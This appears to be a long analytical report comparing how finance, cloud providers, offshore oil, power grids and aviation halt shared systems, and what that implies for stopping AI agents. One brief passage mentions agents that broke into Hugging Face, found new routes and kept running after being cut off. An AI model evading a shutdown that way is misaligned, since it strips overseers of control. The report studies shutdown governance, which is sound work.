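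Exchanges can cancel a firm's orders when the firm fails to do so itself. The FCA Handbook's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires a trading venue to be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders if the member asks because it is technically unable to cancel them, if the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after the venue or a regulator has suspended the member. The second case resembles what happened at Knight, but Knight's orders were filled almost at once, and only unfilled orders can be cancelled.

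Circuit breakers halt trading for everyone. US exchanges pause all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. At 20% they close for the day. Market-wide halts occurred on four days in March 2020. Other breakers apply to individual stocks and typically pause trading for five minutes. The exchanges operate the breakers under rules that the regulator has approved. The thresholds are public and the halts are automatic, so nobody has to decide during a panic whether to stop the market.

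However, a poorly chosen threshold can cause panic. In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after 7%. Investors who feared being locked in rushed to sell as prices approached the limit. The market closed early twice in four days, and the authorities suspended the scheme.

| Cut-off | Who holds it | What triggers it | What it cannot do |
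|---|---|---|---|
| Checks before an order is sent | The broker | A preset limit, automatically | Catch a fault that stays inside the limits |
| Kill functionality | The trading firm | One decision by the firm | Undo completed trades |
| Venue's cancellation power | The exchange | A member's request, erroneous duplicates or a suspension | Reach orders on other exchanges |
| Single-stock pause | The exchanges | A sharp price move, automatically | Identify the firm responsible |
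| Market-wide circuit breaker | The exchanges, under regulators' rules | A fall in the index, automatically | Notice errors that cancel out across stocks |

### When an AI agent holds the card

The card networks have fitted agents into the existing chain. In the services Visa and Mastercard described in 2025, an agent receives a token, a substitute for the customer's real card number that works only for that agent and within limits the customer has set. Mastercard registers and verifies agents before they can pay. Visa also has a protocol in which an approved agent signs its messages to a shop with a cryptographic key, so the shop can tell it from an unknown bot. Callsign's *Agentic banking has already arrived and your fraud stack can't see it* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells fraud detection, reports that by July Visa was announcing live purchases by agents at merchants across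 Europe.

The issuer or the network revokes the permission by suspending the token, usually at the customer's request or because something looks wrong. The agent's next payment then fails, but the customer's plastic card and any other agents keep working. Payments the issuer has already approved still go through. In the bank example, tokens would give each customer's agent its own key, but they would not have revealed the double payments.

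Google published its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025 with more than 60 partners. The protocol adds a record of what the customer agreed to. If the customer is present, they sign the final basket. If not, they sign an instruction beforehand, such as "buy two tickets for under 200 euros before Friday", and the agent must stay within it. From one of these signed documents, called mandates, the network and the issuer can see that an agent is involved and whether a person was there.

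A mandate is better evidence than a token, but it is a weak way to stop an agent because the customer cannot unsign it. To stop the agent before the mandate expires, someone in the chain, usually the issuer, has to know that the customer has changed their mind and refuse the payment. A mandate that named the invoice could have prevented the double payments. A rule of one payment per invoice number would block a second payment for any reminder that quotes the original number. A mandate to "pay my suppliers, up to 20,000 euros a month" would have allowed all of the double payments.

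Many people's agents use none of this. They log in to online banking with the customer's own password, so the bank has no token to suspend. It can lock the account, but that locks out the customer too. In the autumn of 2026, large North American banks started to shut these agents out. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* (2026) reported on 23 October that US banks were restricting them over worries about unauthorised transactions, security and liability. Some of Canada's largest banks had also moved to keep third-party agents out of online banking, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Some Canadian banks blocking personal AI agents amid security concerns* (2026). By 20 November, major US banks were telling customers that they would bear the losses if their agent made a mistake or was hacked, according to Collins's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*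 (2026).

Such a ban may not work well as a halt. Faulkner, who works with banks, said in October that they "cannot reliably distinguish" a human customer from an agent acting for one. A bank cannot stop an agent it does not recognise. It can write into its terms who pays afterwards, which protects the bank but does not stop the agent.

The broker Robinhood instead offers accounts for agents that hold separate funds and have spending limits and a kill switch, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. The customer bears the risk there too, but can lose only what is in that account and can stop the agent without closing anything else.

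Regulators have mostly issued warnings so far. In December 2025 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said that banks' race to adopt agents created new risks for retail customers, according to Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee had warned in April 2025 that firms using similar models might all trade the same way under stress, and that banks were coming to depend on a few AI and cloud suppliers. The FCA's *The Mills Review* expects AI tools to develop into agents that manage people's money, and sees real benefits for savers in Britain, who have £300 billion in low-interest accounts. An agent could help its owner by moving idle cash to a better account, but if millions of agents moved cash out of the same bank on the same afternoon, they could cause a bank run, and deposits have no automatic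 circuit breaker.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Finance decides in advance who can stop trading. A broker knows that it runs the pre-trade checks, and an exchange knows when it may cancel a member's orders, so neither has to negotiate while orders pour in. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), in the FCA Handbook, also requires a trading firm to establish methods for testing an algorithm before deploying or substantially updating it. These practices are easy to copy, and an AI vendor could rehearse a shutdown of its payments agent every quarter. But they don't guarantee safety. A rule, a compliance department and a signed certificate did not prevent Knight's failure, and after its 2024 review of pre-trade controls, ESMA still found practices that were not always robust.

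The comparison works best where an AI system needs an intermediary's approval to do harm. A share order has no effect until an exchange accepts it, and a card payment does not go through until the issuer approves it, so the exchange or issuer can stop the damage without understanding the program behind it. This applies to the payments agent but not to an agent that writes malicious software, because no licensed intermediary has to approve that agent's output first.

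Limits are also easier to set in finance. Knight could have set a dollar limit at which the router had to stop, and even a badly chosen one would have saved most of the money. It is much harder to decide how many wrong medical summaries or subtly biased loan scores should trigger a halt, and somebody has to recognise them as wrong before anyone can count them. A brief pause in trading is also usually tolerable, but a hospital or power grid that relies on an AI system may not be able to wait 15 minutes.

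If an exchange had cut Knight's connection, the orders to that exchange would have stopped, and Power Peg did not search for another way into the market. The agents that broke into Hugging Face could find new routes, and they kept running after the company cut them off. Blocking such an agent's access delays it, but someone still has to stop it where it runs.

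## What do cloud outages show about stopping shared systems?

An AI agent usually runs in a data centre owned by one of a few cloud companies. These companies rarely shut down a large service on purpose, but their services do fail by accident, and the companies often publish minute-by-minute accounts afterwards. These accounts show which parts of a shared system stop together, who can still reach the controls, and how long a restart takes. They are weaker evidence about who would be willing to order a halt, because nobody ordered these outages. The companies also wrote the accounts themselves and had good reason to stress how fast they reacted.

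### Four outages, minute by minute

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows computers. On 19 July 2024 it sent customers a routine file of new attack patterns. One entry made the software look for a 21st piece of data in a list of 20, so it read past the end of the list and crashed Windows. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27.

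Computers that connected after CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file were safe. The withdrawal did not help those that had already crashed, because a computer that crashes every time it starts cannot download a correction. Somebody generally had to start each one in a special mode and delete the file by hand, often after looking up a long key to unlock the disk. TechTarget's news report *CrowdStrike* cites Microsoft's count of about 8.5 million affected devices and describes disruption at hospitals and airlines. About 99% of the usual number of machines were online again by 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). In *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024), the company credited the "round-the-clock efforts" of its customers and partners.

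Customers could already choose to stay one or two versions behind on the software itself, but they had no similar choice about the pattern files. CrowdStrike has since given them one and now releases those files in stages.

Google had prepared an emergency control before its outage of 12 June 2025. Two weeks before the outage, it added code to Service Control, a program that checks requests to Google Cloud against each customer's permissions and quotas. The code came with a "red-button" for switching it off, according to a copy of Google's report posted by Ventrata, a Google customer. It had no feature flag, a setting that lets engineers turn on new code one region at a time. A policy change with blank fields then reached every region within seconds, and the new code crashed everywhere (quoted in Willison 2025). Google's engineers started work within two minutes and knew the cause within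 ten. They had the red button ready after about 25 minutes and had applied it everywhere within 40, according to TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage*.

Amazon's outage began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025. Two copies of a program that maintains internet addresses interfered with each other and erased the address of DynamoDB, a database that many AWS services in Northern Virginia depend on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* reports that the company found the fault at 12:38 a.m. and repaired the address at 2:25 a.m.

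Cloudflare's network filters traffic between websites and their visitors. On 18 November 2025 a database change doubled the size of a file that its bot detector reads, and the larger file crashed the software that carries the traffic. Cloudflare (2025) reported that an automated test caught the problem three minutes after the first errors. But a program rebuilt the file every five minutes, and at first some of the rebuilt files were correct, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, went down at the same time by coincidence, and the engineers suspected an attack.

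| Outage | Detection | Decisive action | Recovery | What clients could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | No time published | CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes | About 99% of machines after ten days | Repair each machine by hand |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Within 2 minutes | Google finished applying the red button within 40 minutes | About 3 hours | Keep using what was already running |
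| AWS, October 2025 | At once; cause found after 50 minutes | AWS restored the address after 157 minutes | 14 and a half hours | Use copies in other regions, if they had any |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | 3 minutes | Cloudflare stopped the bad file after 176 minutes | 5 hours 38 minutes | Route traffic around Cloudflare, if they could log in |

In each case only the supplier could take the decisive action. Google was much faster than Cloudflare, partly because it had built the switch beforehand and found the cause sooner. A switch for every feature is of little use until somebody knows which one to turn off, and Cloudflare's engineers needed 129 of their 176 minutes to become confident that the file was to blame.

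Emergency controls are software, so they can fail the first time someone uses them. Cloudflare promised more kill switches after the outage. On 5 December 2025, its engineers used an existing one on a type of rule they had never tried it on, which exposed an old bug. For about 25 minutes, customers who accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare served got errors.

### When the controls run on the system they control

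During the Cloudflare outage, customers who wanted to reroute their traffic often had to change a setting in Cloudflare's dashboard. The login page used Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for telling people from bots, and Turnstile was down, so most customers who weren't already logged in were locked out for a total of about two and a half hours.

AWS customers had similar trouble. Many could not sign in to the management console until 1:25 a.m., including some who were trying to manage systems in other regions. Nobody could open a support case until 2:40 a.m. AWS's engineers had to repair some of their own internal tools before they could proceed with the recovery.

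Meanwhile, virtual machines that were already running kept running. AWS tracks each physical server through a "lease" that it must renew every few minutes, and renewal depended on the missing database. Once a server's lease ran out, AWS could not finish shutting down the virtual machines on it, or complete other changes to their state, until the server had a new lease. If the vendor's program had been running in Northern Virginia that night and had not itself needed DynamoDB, it could have gone on paying reminders while the vendor's engineers were unable to log in and turn it off.

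Engineers call the systems that create, change and route resources the control plane. BTW Media's *One policy every region* explains that applications can continue existing work when the control plane fails, but become brittle when they need a new machine, a changed setting or a new credential. Google's outage was this kind of failure. It is the better way to fail for most customers, but the worst for anyone trying to stop an agent, because the agent keeps running while the controls are down.

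The remedy is to keep at least one control separate from the cloud services the agent uses. The bank's rule refusing the agent's payments qualifies if the bank runs its payment system on its own machines, but not if the bank has moved that system to the agent's cloud region or if the duty manager logs in through one of those services.

### A data centre in London loses power

The easiest kind of halt to picture is closing a data centre, and something close to that happened to Google on 20 October 2026. At 06:53 local time, an underground cable fault cut the power to a building that houses one of the three zones in Google's London region. A second cable was available, but staff had disconnected it for repairs. Google Cloud (2026) reported that the generator controllers still sensed voltage on the disconnected cable, so they never started the generators. Because of the same false reading, the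 system also blocked the staff's attempt to switch the supply remotely. The batteries ran out within minutes, and the zone lost power.

New batch jobs on Dataflow, Google's data-processing service, went to other zones within about a minute. An operator who had cut the power to stop a dangerous job would have stopped that job, but the next one would have run in another zone. The interrupted jobs resumed when power returned, with no data lost, and users could not cancel them until then. An operator using a power cut as a deliberate halt would also need to keep the jobs from resuming afterwards.

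Rerouting also went wrong in places. Some databases failed to move, and the work that did move crowded the neighbouring zones, causing errors even for customers who had nothing in the building that was down.

Failover software moves work away from failed machines. Like the vendor's self-restarting containers, it can undo a deliberate halt, so somebody has to disable it first. In the AWS outage, automatic checks wrongly marked healthy machines as faulty and took them out of service. AWS detected this at 6:52 a.m. but did not switch off the automatic failover until 9:36. It has since promised to limit how much capacity one load balancer (a program that shares traffic among machines) can remove. An automatic halt for AI agents would need a similar limit, or one false alarm could stop every customer's agent at once.

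### One company, thousands of clients

Clients often do not know how many of their suppliers depend on the same company. The Cloudflare failure affected X, OpenAI and Anthropic at the same time, according to ThousandEyes' *The Internet Report*. A bank that kept an Anthropic model as its fallback for an OpenAI one could have lost both. The fault in Amazon's Northern Virginia region took down the messaging app Signal for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*. It also briefly affected some users of Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, in every region of the world, because a defect made the service look up users' credentials in Northern Virginia.

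AI models also have shared parts. On 27 February 2026 Google changed a setting in the safety filter that serves all its Gemini models. The filter lost capacity, and for nearly two hours errors affected customers of seven Gemini models and products built on those models, including Google's own support agent. Google could presumably interrupt the models the same way on purpose.

When many organizations depend on one cloud company, a broad halt is easy to carry out because that company can do it alone and everyone knows whom to call. But the halt is also hard to justify, since nearly everyone who loses service has nothing to do with the danger.

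### Restarting is a separate job

AWS repaired the database address in 157 minutes and then needed almost twelve more hours to recover. When the database came back, so many servers tried to renew their leases at once that the attempts timed out and joined the queue again. AWS had no established procedure for this. Its engineers tried several fixes, then at 4:14 a.m. slowed the incoming work and restarted the lease managers selectively. They had restored the leases by 5:28 a.m., but by then a backlog of network changes had built up, and many new virtual machines started without a working connection.

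Google had a smaller version of the same problem in June 2025. According to BestHub's summary of Google's findings, the crashed programs all restarted at once, without random delays between attempts, and overloaded the database they read from. Most regions were stable within two hours, but the central US region took longer, according to ilert's *Postmortem Library*.

In London, the computer halls had power again by 08:20, but most customers waited until about 13:00 for service. Google's responders held services back while the storage devices checked themselves for damage, then let traffic in gradually. The operator does not always control the timing. In June 2026, a fire at another company's data centre in Delhi forced an emergency shutdown of Google's network equipment, and Google needed safety clearance before it could restore the lost capacity. Service there did not return to normal until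 26 June.

If the vendor halts the payments agent for a day, 200 queued payments and many unread invoices will be waiting when it restarts, and the agents for customers of thirty-one banks will all have backlogs to process. The vendor should first clear the duplicates from the queue, then restart the agent for a few customers with a low payment limit, and only then for the rest.

### The outages of November 2026 and the price of stopping

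Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the government and the companies saw no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack, and that Microsoft ruled out AI as the cause of its own. AI may have contributed indirectly to the NSA outage, which the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed on the patching of a widely used programming language in which AI had helped find flaws.

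*Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the outage reached 74 countries. Microsoft (2026) traced it to a hidden defect that surfaced only when planned maintenance, a shift of Teams traffic and peak hours in North America coincided. As servers stopped responding, the service automatically redistributed their traffic, which presumably increased the load on the remaining servers.

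The FAA's outage led to a deliberate halt. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the agency's network, blames two incompatible types of router, which flooded the system with messages. By about 3:30 p.m. on 13 November, the trouble had spread to 17 of the 22 centres that control aircraft between airports. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced a nationwide ground stop, and traffic resumed at 8:15 p.m., according to Hanson (2026) in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*. Richardson (2026), in *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure*, reports that the disruption led to nearly 20,000 cancelled flights. The FAA then stopped installing new routers, a much narrower halt that delayed no passengers.

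The government could ground the flights without the contractor's help. Despite the cost, this was also an easier decision than most AI operators would face, because everyone understands why aircraft should not take off when controllers may lose contact with them, and an aircraft at the gate is safe. Operators of a faulty AI system often know what stopping it would cost but not how dangerous it is. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike outage directly cost the largest US companies $5.4 billion. An engineer who halts a service of that size will have to justify the cost, and if the halt works, nobody may ever see the harm it prevented. Companies also respond to outages by adding spare capacity and automatic failover, which make the next deliberate halt harder. Outages can't show how often these pressures would prevent a halt, since in most of them nobody had to decide whether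 to stop the system.

A short, planned halt would probably be less disruptive than an accidental outage, because an operator who chooses to stop can warn clients, pick a quiet hour and let work in progress finish. But a deliberate halt may last longer, because engineers try to end an outage from its first minute. Fable 5, for example, was unavailable for 18 days.

Having a fallback changes the trade-offs of stopping a shared system more than having a better switch does. After the Cloudflare outage, Krebs on Security (2025) published a list of questions for affected companies. The questions included whether staff had moved work to personal devices, whether anyone had opened new supplier accounts "just for now", and who had approved the emergency routing changes. The last question was what fallback the company planned to use next time instead of improvising.

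For a deliberate halt, the fallback should do the job differently, because a copy of the same agent in another region would repeat the same mistakes. It must also work without the halted system. The bank's staff can pay urgent invoices by hand only if they have a list of them, and if that list is stored only in the vendor's program, they can't get it during a halt. Staff also need to practice using the fallback. Since the October power failure, Google has had its on-site staff in London rehearse the emergency power procedure twice per shift. If the bank's staff had rehearsed paying by hand, a halt would mean a day of overtime for the duty manager rather than possibly thousands of unpaid suppliers.

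### What financial regulators can order

Because banks depend on a few technology companies, the EU and Britain have both put those companies under direct supervision. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. On 18 November 2025, the day of the Cloudflare outage, the EU's financial supervisors named the first 19 "critical" suppliers. The list included AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not Cloudflare, OpenAI or Anthropic.

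Under DORA, a lead supervisor can inspect a critical supplier, demand information from it and recommend changes, but cannot order it to switch anything off. The supervisor can impose daily penalties on a supplier that withholds information or obstructs an inspection, but not on one that rejects a recommendation.

National regulators can act on the banks instead. As a last resort, they may require a bank to suspend some or all of its use of a critical supplier's service until the supplier has dealt with the risk, and if necessary to end the contract. The service would keep running for everyone else. The process is also slow, since the supplier first has 60 days to say whether it will follow the recommendations. DORA also requires banks to prepare exit plans for services that support critical functions. These may be more useful for halting use in practice, because a bank with a tested plan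 can leave without waiting for an order.

British regulators have a stronger power on paper. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party". The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority can then direct that supplier to do something or not to do it. The wording looks broad enough to cover suspending a faulty AI service, but Parliament wrote it to keep services running, and nobody has tested it for a halt. The regulators can also bar a supplier that breaks the rules from serving financial firms. These powers apply only to designated suppliers, and in January 2026 a parliamentary committee complained that the Treasury had not designated any.

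## Who could stop the work in joint ventures and other shared operations?

An offshore oil field usually belongs to several companies, because a single deep-water well can cost more than $100 million and find nothing. Under a joint operating agreement, one of the owners, the operator, runs the field for all of them, hiring the contractors and directing the daily work. The owners vote, in proportion to their shares, on the yearly budget, on new wells and on spending above a set limit. These agreements are mostly confidential, but the industry publishes model forms with broadly similar terms.

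A vote can take days, so the model forms include an emergency clause. In a fire, an explosion or another sudden emergency, the operator may do and spend whatever it considers necessary to protect life and property, and it reports to its partners as soon as it can. The partners pay their shares of the cost and can normally recover losses from the operator only for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, so an operator that halts production over a false alarm does not bear the loss alone. The vendor of the payments agent has no such protection. If it freezes the queue for thirty-one banks and turns out to be wrong, it loses the fees and may face claims from its customers.

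Cost sharing is less dependable after a disaster. When BP's Macondo well blew out in 2010, its two partners at first refused to pay their part of the bill. They later settled with BP for a total of about $5 billion.

*Stop-work authority* gives people who have no vote the right to halt work. Any worker on a site may stop a job that looks dangerous, whichever company employs them. The crew makes the job safe, and work resumes only when the person in charge of the site is satisfied that the danger has passed. This matters offshore because most people on a platform work for contractors. Contractors' workers made up 134 of the 165 people who died on the Piper Alpha platform in 1988, according to CMS's *Caledonia North Sea Limited against British Telecommunications Plc and linked appeals*.

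Workers who fear for their jobs may not use their right to stop work. In a British parliamentary debate (Hansard, 1991), the MP Chris Mullin said that contract workers who asked questions, even about safety, would have "not required back" put on their file. The energy secretary, John Wakeham, asked for evidence and said the government would not tolerate victimisation. Parliament passed a law against such victimisation the next year. The right also covers only the task at hand, so a welder can stop a weld but cannot make the next platform close its pipeline.

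### Piper Alpha, 6 July 1988

Occidental operated the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea for itself and its partners. It also ran the neighbouring Claymore platform, and Texaco ran a third, Tartan. Oil from all three flowed to the Orkney Islands through one shared pipeline.

At about 22:00 an explosion wrecked Piper's control room. An operator pressed the emergency stop before he escaped, but a valve on the oil export line apparently failed to close tightly. Tartan and Claymore were still pumping, and the pressure in the shared line pushed their oil back onto Piper, where it fed a fire beneath the high-pressure gas pipelines. The gas line from Tartan burst at about 22:20, and two more burst within the next hour. The disaster killed 167 people, including two rescuers.

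British law had required every platform to have a manager in charge since the 1970s, so the managers of Tartan and Claymore had the authority and the means to stop their own production, but they waited for orders from Aberdeen. Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha* explains that the crews "did not feel empowered" to stop without instructions from shore, and The Press and Journal also reports that they did not believe they had the authority. Lord Cullen's public inquiry found the managers poorly prepared for an emergency on a connected platform. The explosion had also cut Piper's communications, so nobody there could ask them to stop.

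Macleod and Richardson (2018), in *Piper Alpha*, report that Tartan began to shut down oil production at about 22:40 and Claymore at about 23:00. They think stopping the oil earlier would probably have helped, but stopping the gas earlier almost certainly would not, because the pipelines held far too much gas to release in time. But they consider Piper doomed once the first gas line had burst, and by some accounts the managers learned of the explosion only shortly before that. Even with clearer authority, the managers might therefore have acted too late. A standing rule to stop pumping if they lost contact with Piper would have had a better chance of working.

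The government accepted Cullen's 106 recommendations (Hansard, 1990). On the day his report came out, it also asked operators to act on their emergency procedures for pipelines (Hansard, 1991). New rules on emergency shutdown valves had come earlier, after the energy department's own investigation. The largest change moved the burden of proof to operators, who now had to give the safety regulator a "safety case", a document showing how they controlled the major hazards. An installation without an approved safety case had to shut down, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety*.

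### Deepwater Horizon, 20 April 2010

BP operated the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and owned 65% of it. BP leased the Deepwater Horizon rig from Transocean, whose crew did the drilling, and other contractors supplied the cement and the drilling fluid. If the well got out of control, the crew's last resort was the emergency disconnect, a button that seals the well at the seabed and releases the rig so it can move away.

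Several people could press it. In a transcript reproduced by Awesome Stories, Jimmy Harrell, Transocean's installation manager on the rig, testified that he, the driller, the drilling supervisor and "at times" the captain had the authority. The installation manager was in command while the rig was drilling, and the captain took over in an emergency. gCaptain's *Deepwater Horizon Hearings* notes that command therefore changed hands when the rig exploded. When investigators asked Paul Johnson, a Transocean manager on shore, about who was in charge, he replied, "It never occurred to me to ask." Johnson also acknowledged that the company had no written policy on the handover, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chaos described as BP hearings resume* (2010).

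After the first explosion, at about 21:49, the rig's chief engineer ran to the bridge and asked Chris Pleasant, who was at the control panel, whether he had activated the disconnect. Pleasant said he needed approval first, according to the engineer's statement in the Associated Press' *Workers describe bureaucracy, technical failures before Gulf rig exploded*. He pressed the button about seven minutes after the explosion. Eleven people died, and the rig stayed attached to the well, probably because the explosion had already damaged the lines to the seabed equipment.

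The hour before those minutes mattered more. *More on the Deepwater Horizon BOP failure* (Bud's Offshore Energy, 2011) argues that the workers would probably have been safe if the rig had left before the first surge from the well. But the crew had misread a pressure test that evening, and then missed signs for most of an hour that oil and gas were entering the well. They didn't disconnect because they believed the well was sealed.

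At the later trial, Transocean defended the captain for waiting for the installation manager. Oil & Gas IQ's *Gavels in the Gulf* summarizes the company's argument that the drill crew was already closing valves on the well, that this was better than disconnecting immediately, and that communication between the bridge and the driller mattered more than rank. This is reasonable as long as the bridge can reach the driller, but after the explosion it could not.

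A disconnect in March 2006 went much better. According to BSEE, the US offshore safety regulator, a rig was having trouble holding its position in a strong current. The contractor's policy set a red alert at 80% of the rig's available power. An engine failed at 08:17, the load passed that limit, and the installation manager ordered the disconnect at 08:22. The crew had already gone to yellow alert and begun to secure the well, so they had much more warning than the crew at Macondo, and they also had a numerical threshold for when to act.

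In 2013 US regulators made stop-work authority compulsory offshore. They also required each operator to identify one person with "ultimate work authority" over a facility, including when several vessels or platforms work together. Whenever command passed to someone else, the operator had to make sure everyone knew who held that authority.

### The blackout of 14 August 2003

Grid operators sometimes cut off some customers to keep the power on for the rest, which is called load shedding. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* describes automatic equipment that sheds load when the grid's frequency falls, which happens when demand exceeds supply. In northern Ohio that afternoon, the first symptom was falling voltage, so operators would have had to shed load by hand.

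The local utility, FirstEnergy, could have cut off its own customers, but its alarm software had failed shortly after 14:00 without its operators noticing. Three of its main power lines touched trees and shut off between 15:05 and 15:41. The regional coordinator, whose job was to watch the wider grid, had incomplete data and less clear authority over the utilities. Nobody cut off enough customers, and just before 16:06 another major line failed. The collapse spread across the north-east within minutes.

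The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) concluded that cutting about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before that line failed could have prevented the wider blackout. According to the task force's *Interim Report* (2003), the blackout cut off 61,800 megawatts, about forty times as much, and affected some 50 million people. An operator who had cut power around Cleveland and Akron in time would have found it very hard to prove afterwards that the cut was necessary.

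The task force recommended protecting operators from lawsuits and retaliation when they shed load under approved guidelines, and clarifying who had what authority in an emergency. Knowledge Problem's *Final Blackout Report Released Today* reports that the task force also called for mandatory reliability standards with penalties. NERC, the industry body that wrote the existing voluntary standards, had found in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* that several organizations broke them. Congress provided for mandatory standards in 2005, and they became enforceable in 2007. They give named grid operators both the authority and the duty to shed load. A utility must obey a coordinator's instruction unless doing so would be unsafe, damage equipment or break the law.

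In February 2021, a winter storm severely tested this kind of authority in Texas, which has its own grid. The grid operator, ERCOT, ordered utilities to cut up to 20,000 megawatts of demand. ERCOT later estimated that the grid had come within five minutes of total collapse, which could have left the state without power for weeks. Millions of people lost heating for hours or days, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm, many of them from cold. In 2023 the Texas Supreme Court ruled that ERCOT was immune from lawsuits over its decisions. Clear authority let ERCOT save the grid, but few private companies would give an order with such consequences without similar legal protection.

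### The Boeing 737 MAX, March 2019

No single body can ground an aircraft type worldwide. Each country's regulator can ban it from the country's airspace, each airline can stop flying its own aircraft, and the manufacturer can only recommend grounding it. By custom, other regulators follow the one that first certified the aircraft, which for Boeing aircraft is the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

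On 10 March 2019 a 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157 people, less than five months after another had crashed off Indonesia with 189 people on board. Regulators and airlines then acted in roughly this order:

| Date | Who grounded the aircraft |
|---|---|
| 10 March | Cayman Airways, for its own two aircraft |
| 11 March | China, then Indonesia; Ethiopian Airlines announces that it has stopped flying its own |
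| 12 March | Singapore, Australia, Britain, the EU and India, among others |
| 13 March | Hong Kong, New Zealand, Vietnam and others, then Canada, then the United States |

Fortune's *Boeing 737 grounded across world* (2019) reports that US allies broke with custom and ignored the FAA's view while the agency was still repeating that it saw no safety issue. The large US airlines that had the 737 MAX kept flying it. President Trump then announced the US grounding, and the FAA issued its order shortly afterwards, according to Channels TV's *Key dates in the Boeing 737 MAX crisis* (2019). The FAA explained that new evidence, including refined satellite tracks, had linked the two crashes.

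China grounded the plane two days before the FAA did because it required less evidence, not because it had better evidence. Each regulator could act without persuading the others, so a cautious country could protect its own passengers, and each grounding made the next one easier. The choice between letting any one party halt a system and requiring agreement also arises outside aviation.

Three days also understates the delay, because the American grounding came 135 days after the first crash. An internal FAA analysis done after that crash had estimated that the aircraft type could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, but the FAA let it fly while Boeing worked on one.

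Axios' *Everything you need to know about the Boeing 737 MAX crashes* (2019) reported that Senator Ted Cruz planned to investigate why the FAA waited to ground the aircraft until virtually every other affected country had done so. Most of the official effort focused on certification instead. FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2022) lists an audit, ordered on 19 March 2019, of how the agency had certified the aircraft, and a special committee on the certification process. A 2020 law tightened certification and gave manufacturers' employees more protection when they report safety problems, but left the power to ground aircraft much as it was.

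Inquiries are held after disasters, so these cases are a poor guide to how often shared operations halt in time. The 2006 disconnect is a rare published example of a successful halt, and halts that prove unnecessary usually leave even less of a record.

| Case | Authority | Means | Delay | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piper Alpha | Each platform's manager | The same managers | About 40 minutes at Tartan and an hour at Claymore | Safety cases and better pipeline emergency procedures |
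| Deepwater Horizon | At least four people, with command changing hands | Panels on the drill floor and the bridge, until the explosion | About seven minutes after the explosion | One named person with ultimate authority |
| 2003 blackout | FirstEnergy, and less clearly the regional coordinator | FirstEnergy | An hour after the first of the three lines failed, with no adequate halt | Mandatory standards and a duty to shed load |
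| 737 MAX | Each national regulator and airline | The same regulators and airlines | One to three days after the second crash | Stricter certification |

### Stargate, and Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI

Some AI companies now share sites and models under arrangements as complicated as those for oil fields. In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX announced Stargate, a venture that planned to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. SoftBank took responsibility for the venture's finances and OpenAI for its operations.

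The announcement did not define OpenAI's role, though it sounds like that of an oil field's operator. At the first site, in Abilene, Texas, Crusoe built the data centre, Oracle runs the computers and OpenAI uses them. OpenAI can stop its own jobs, Oracle can shut down the servers, and whoever manages the building can cut the power. The partners have not said publicly which of them could order the others to act, whether a halt would need a vote, or who would take command in an emergency.

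The grid operator has a clearer public right to switch off such a site than any of Stargate's partners does. A 2025 Texas law generally requires electricity users of 75 megawatts or more that connect after 2025 to install equipment that allows remote disconnection during load shedding. The requirement may therefore not apply to the first buildings at Abilene. The right to disconnect is also limited to electricity shortages, so a utility could not use it because a model was misbehaving.

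Microsoft and OpenAI have published more about their agreement, mostly about ownership, money and the choice of cloud. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most valuable work as well as people. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models would run until 2032 and include models developed after AGI. The panel's verdict could change the companies' commercial rights, but the published terms did not give the panel power to suspend a model.

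Microsoft runs the OpenAI models it sells through Azure on its own systems, separately from OpenAI's service. If OpenAI switched off a dangerous model on its own service, Microsoft's copies would keep running until Microsoft switched them off too. Neither company has published whether OpenAI could require Microsoft to do so. In 2023 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had the rights and the capability to carry on if OpenAI disappeared. That reassures customers, but it would not help anyone trying to stop a model.

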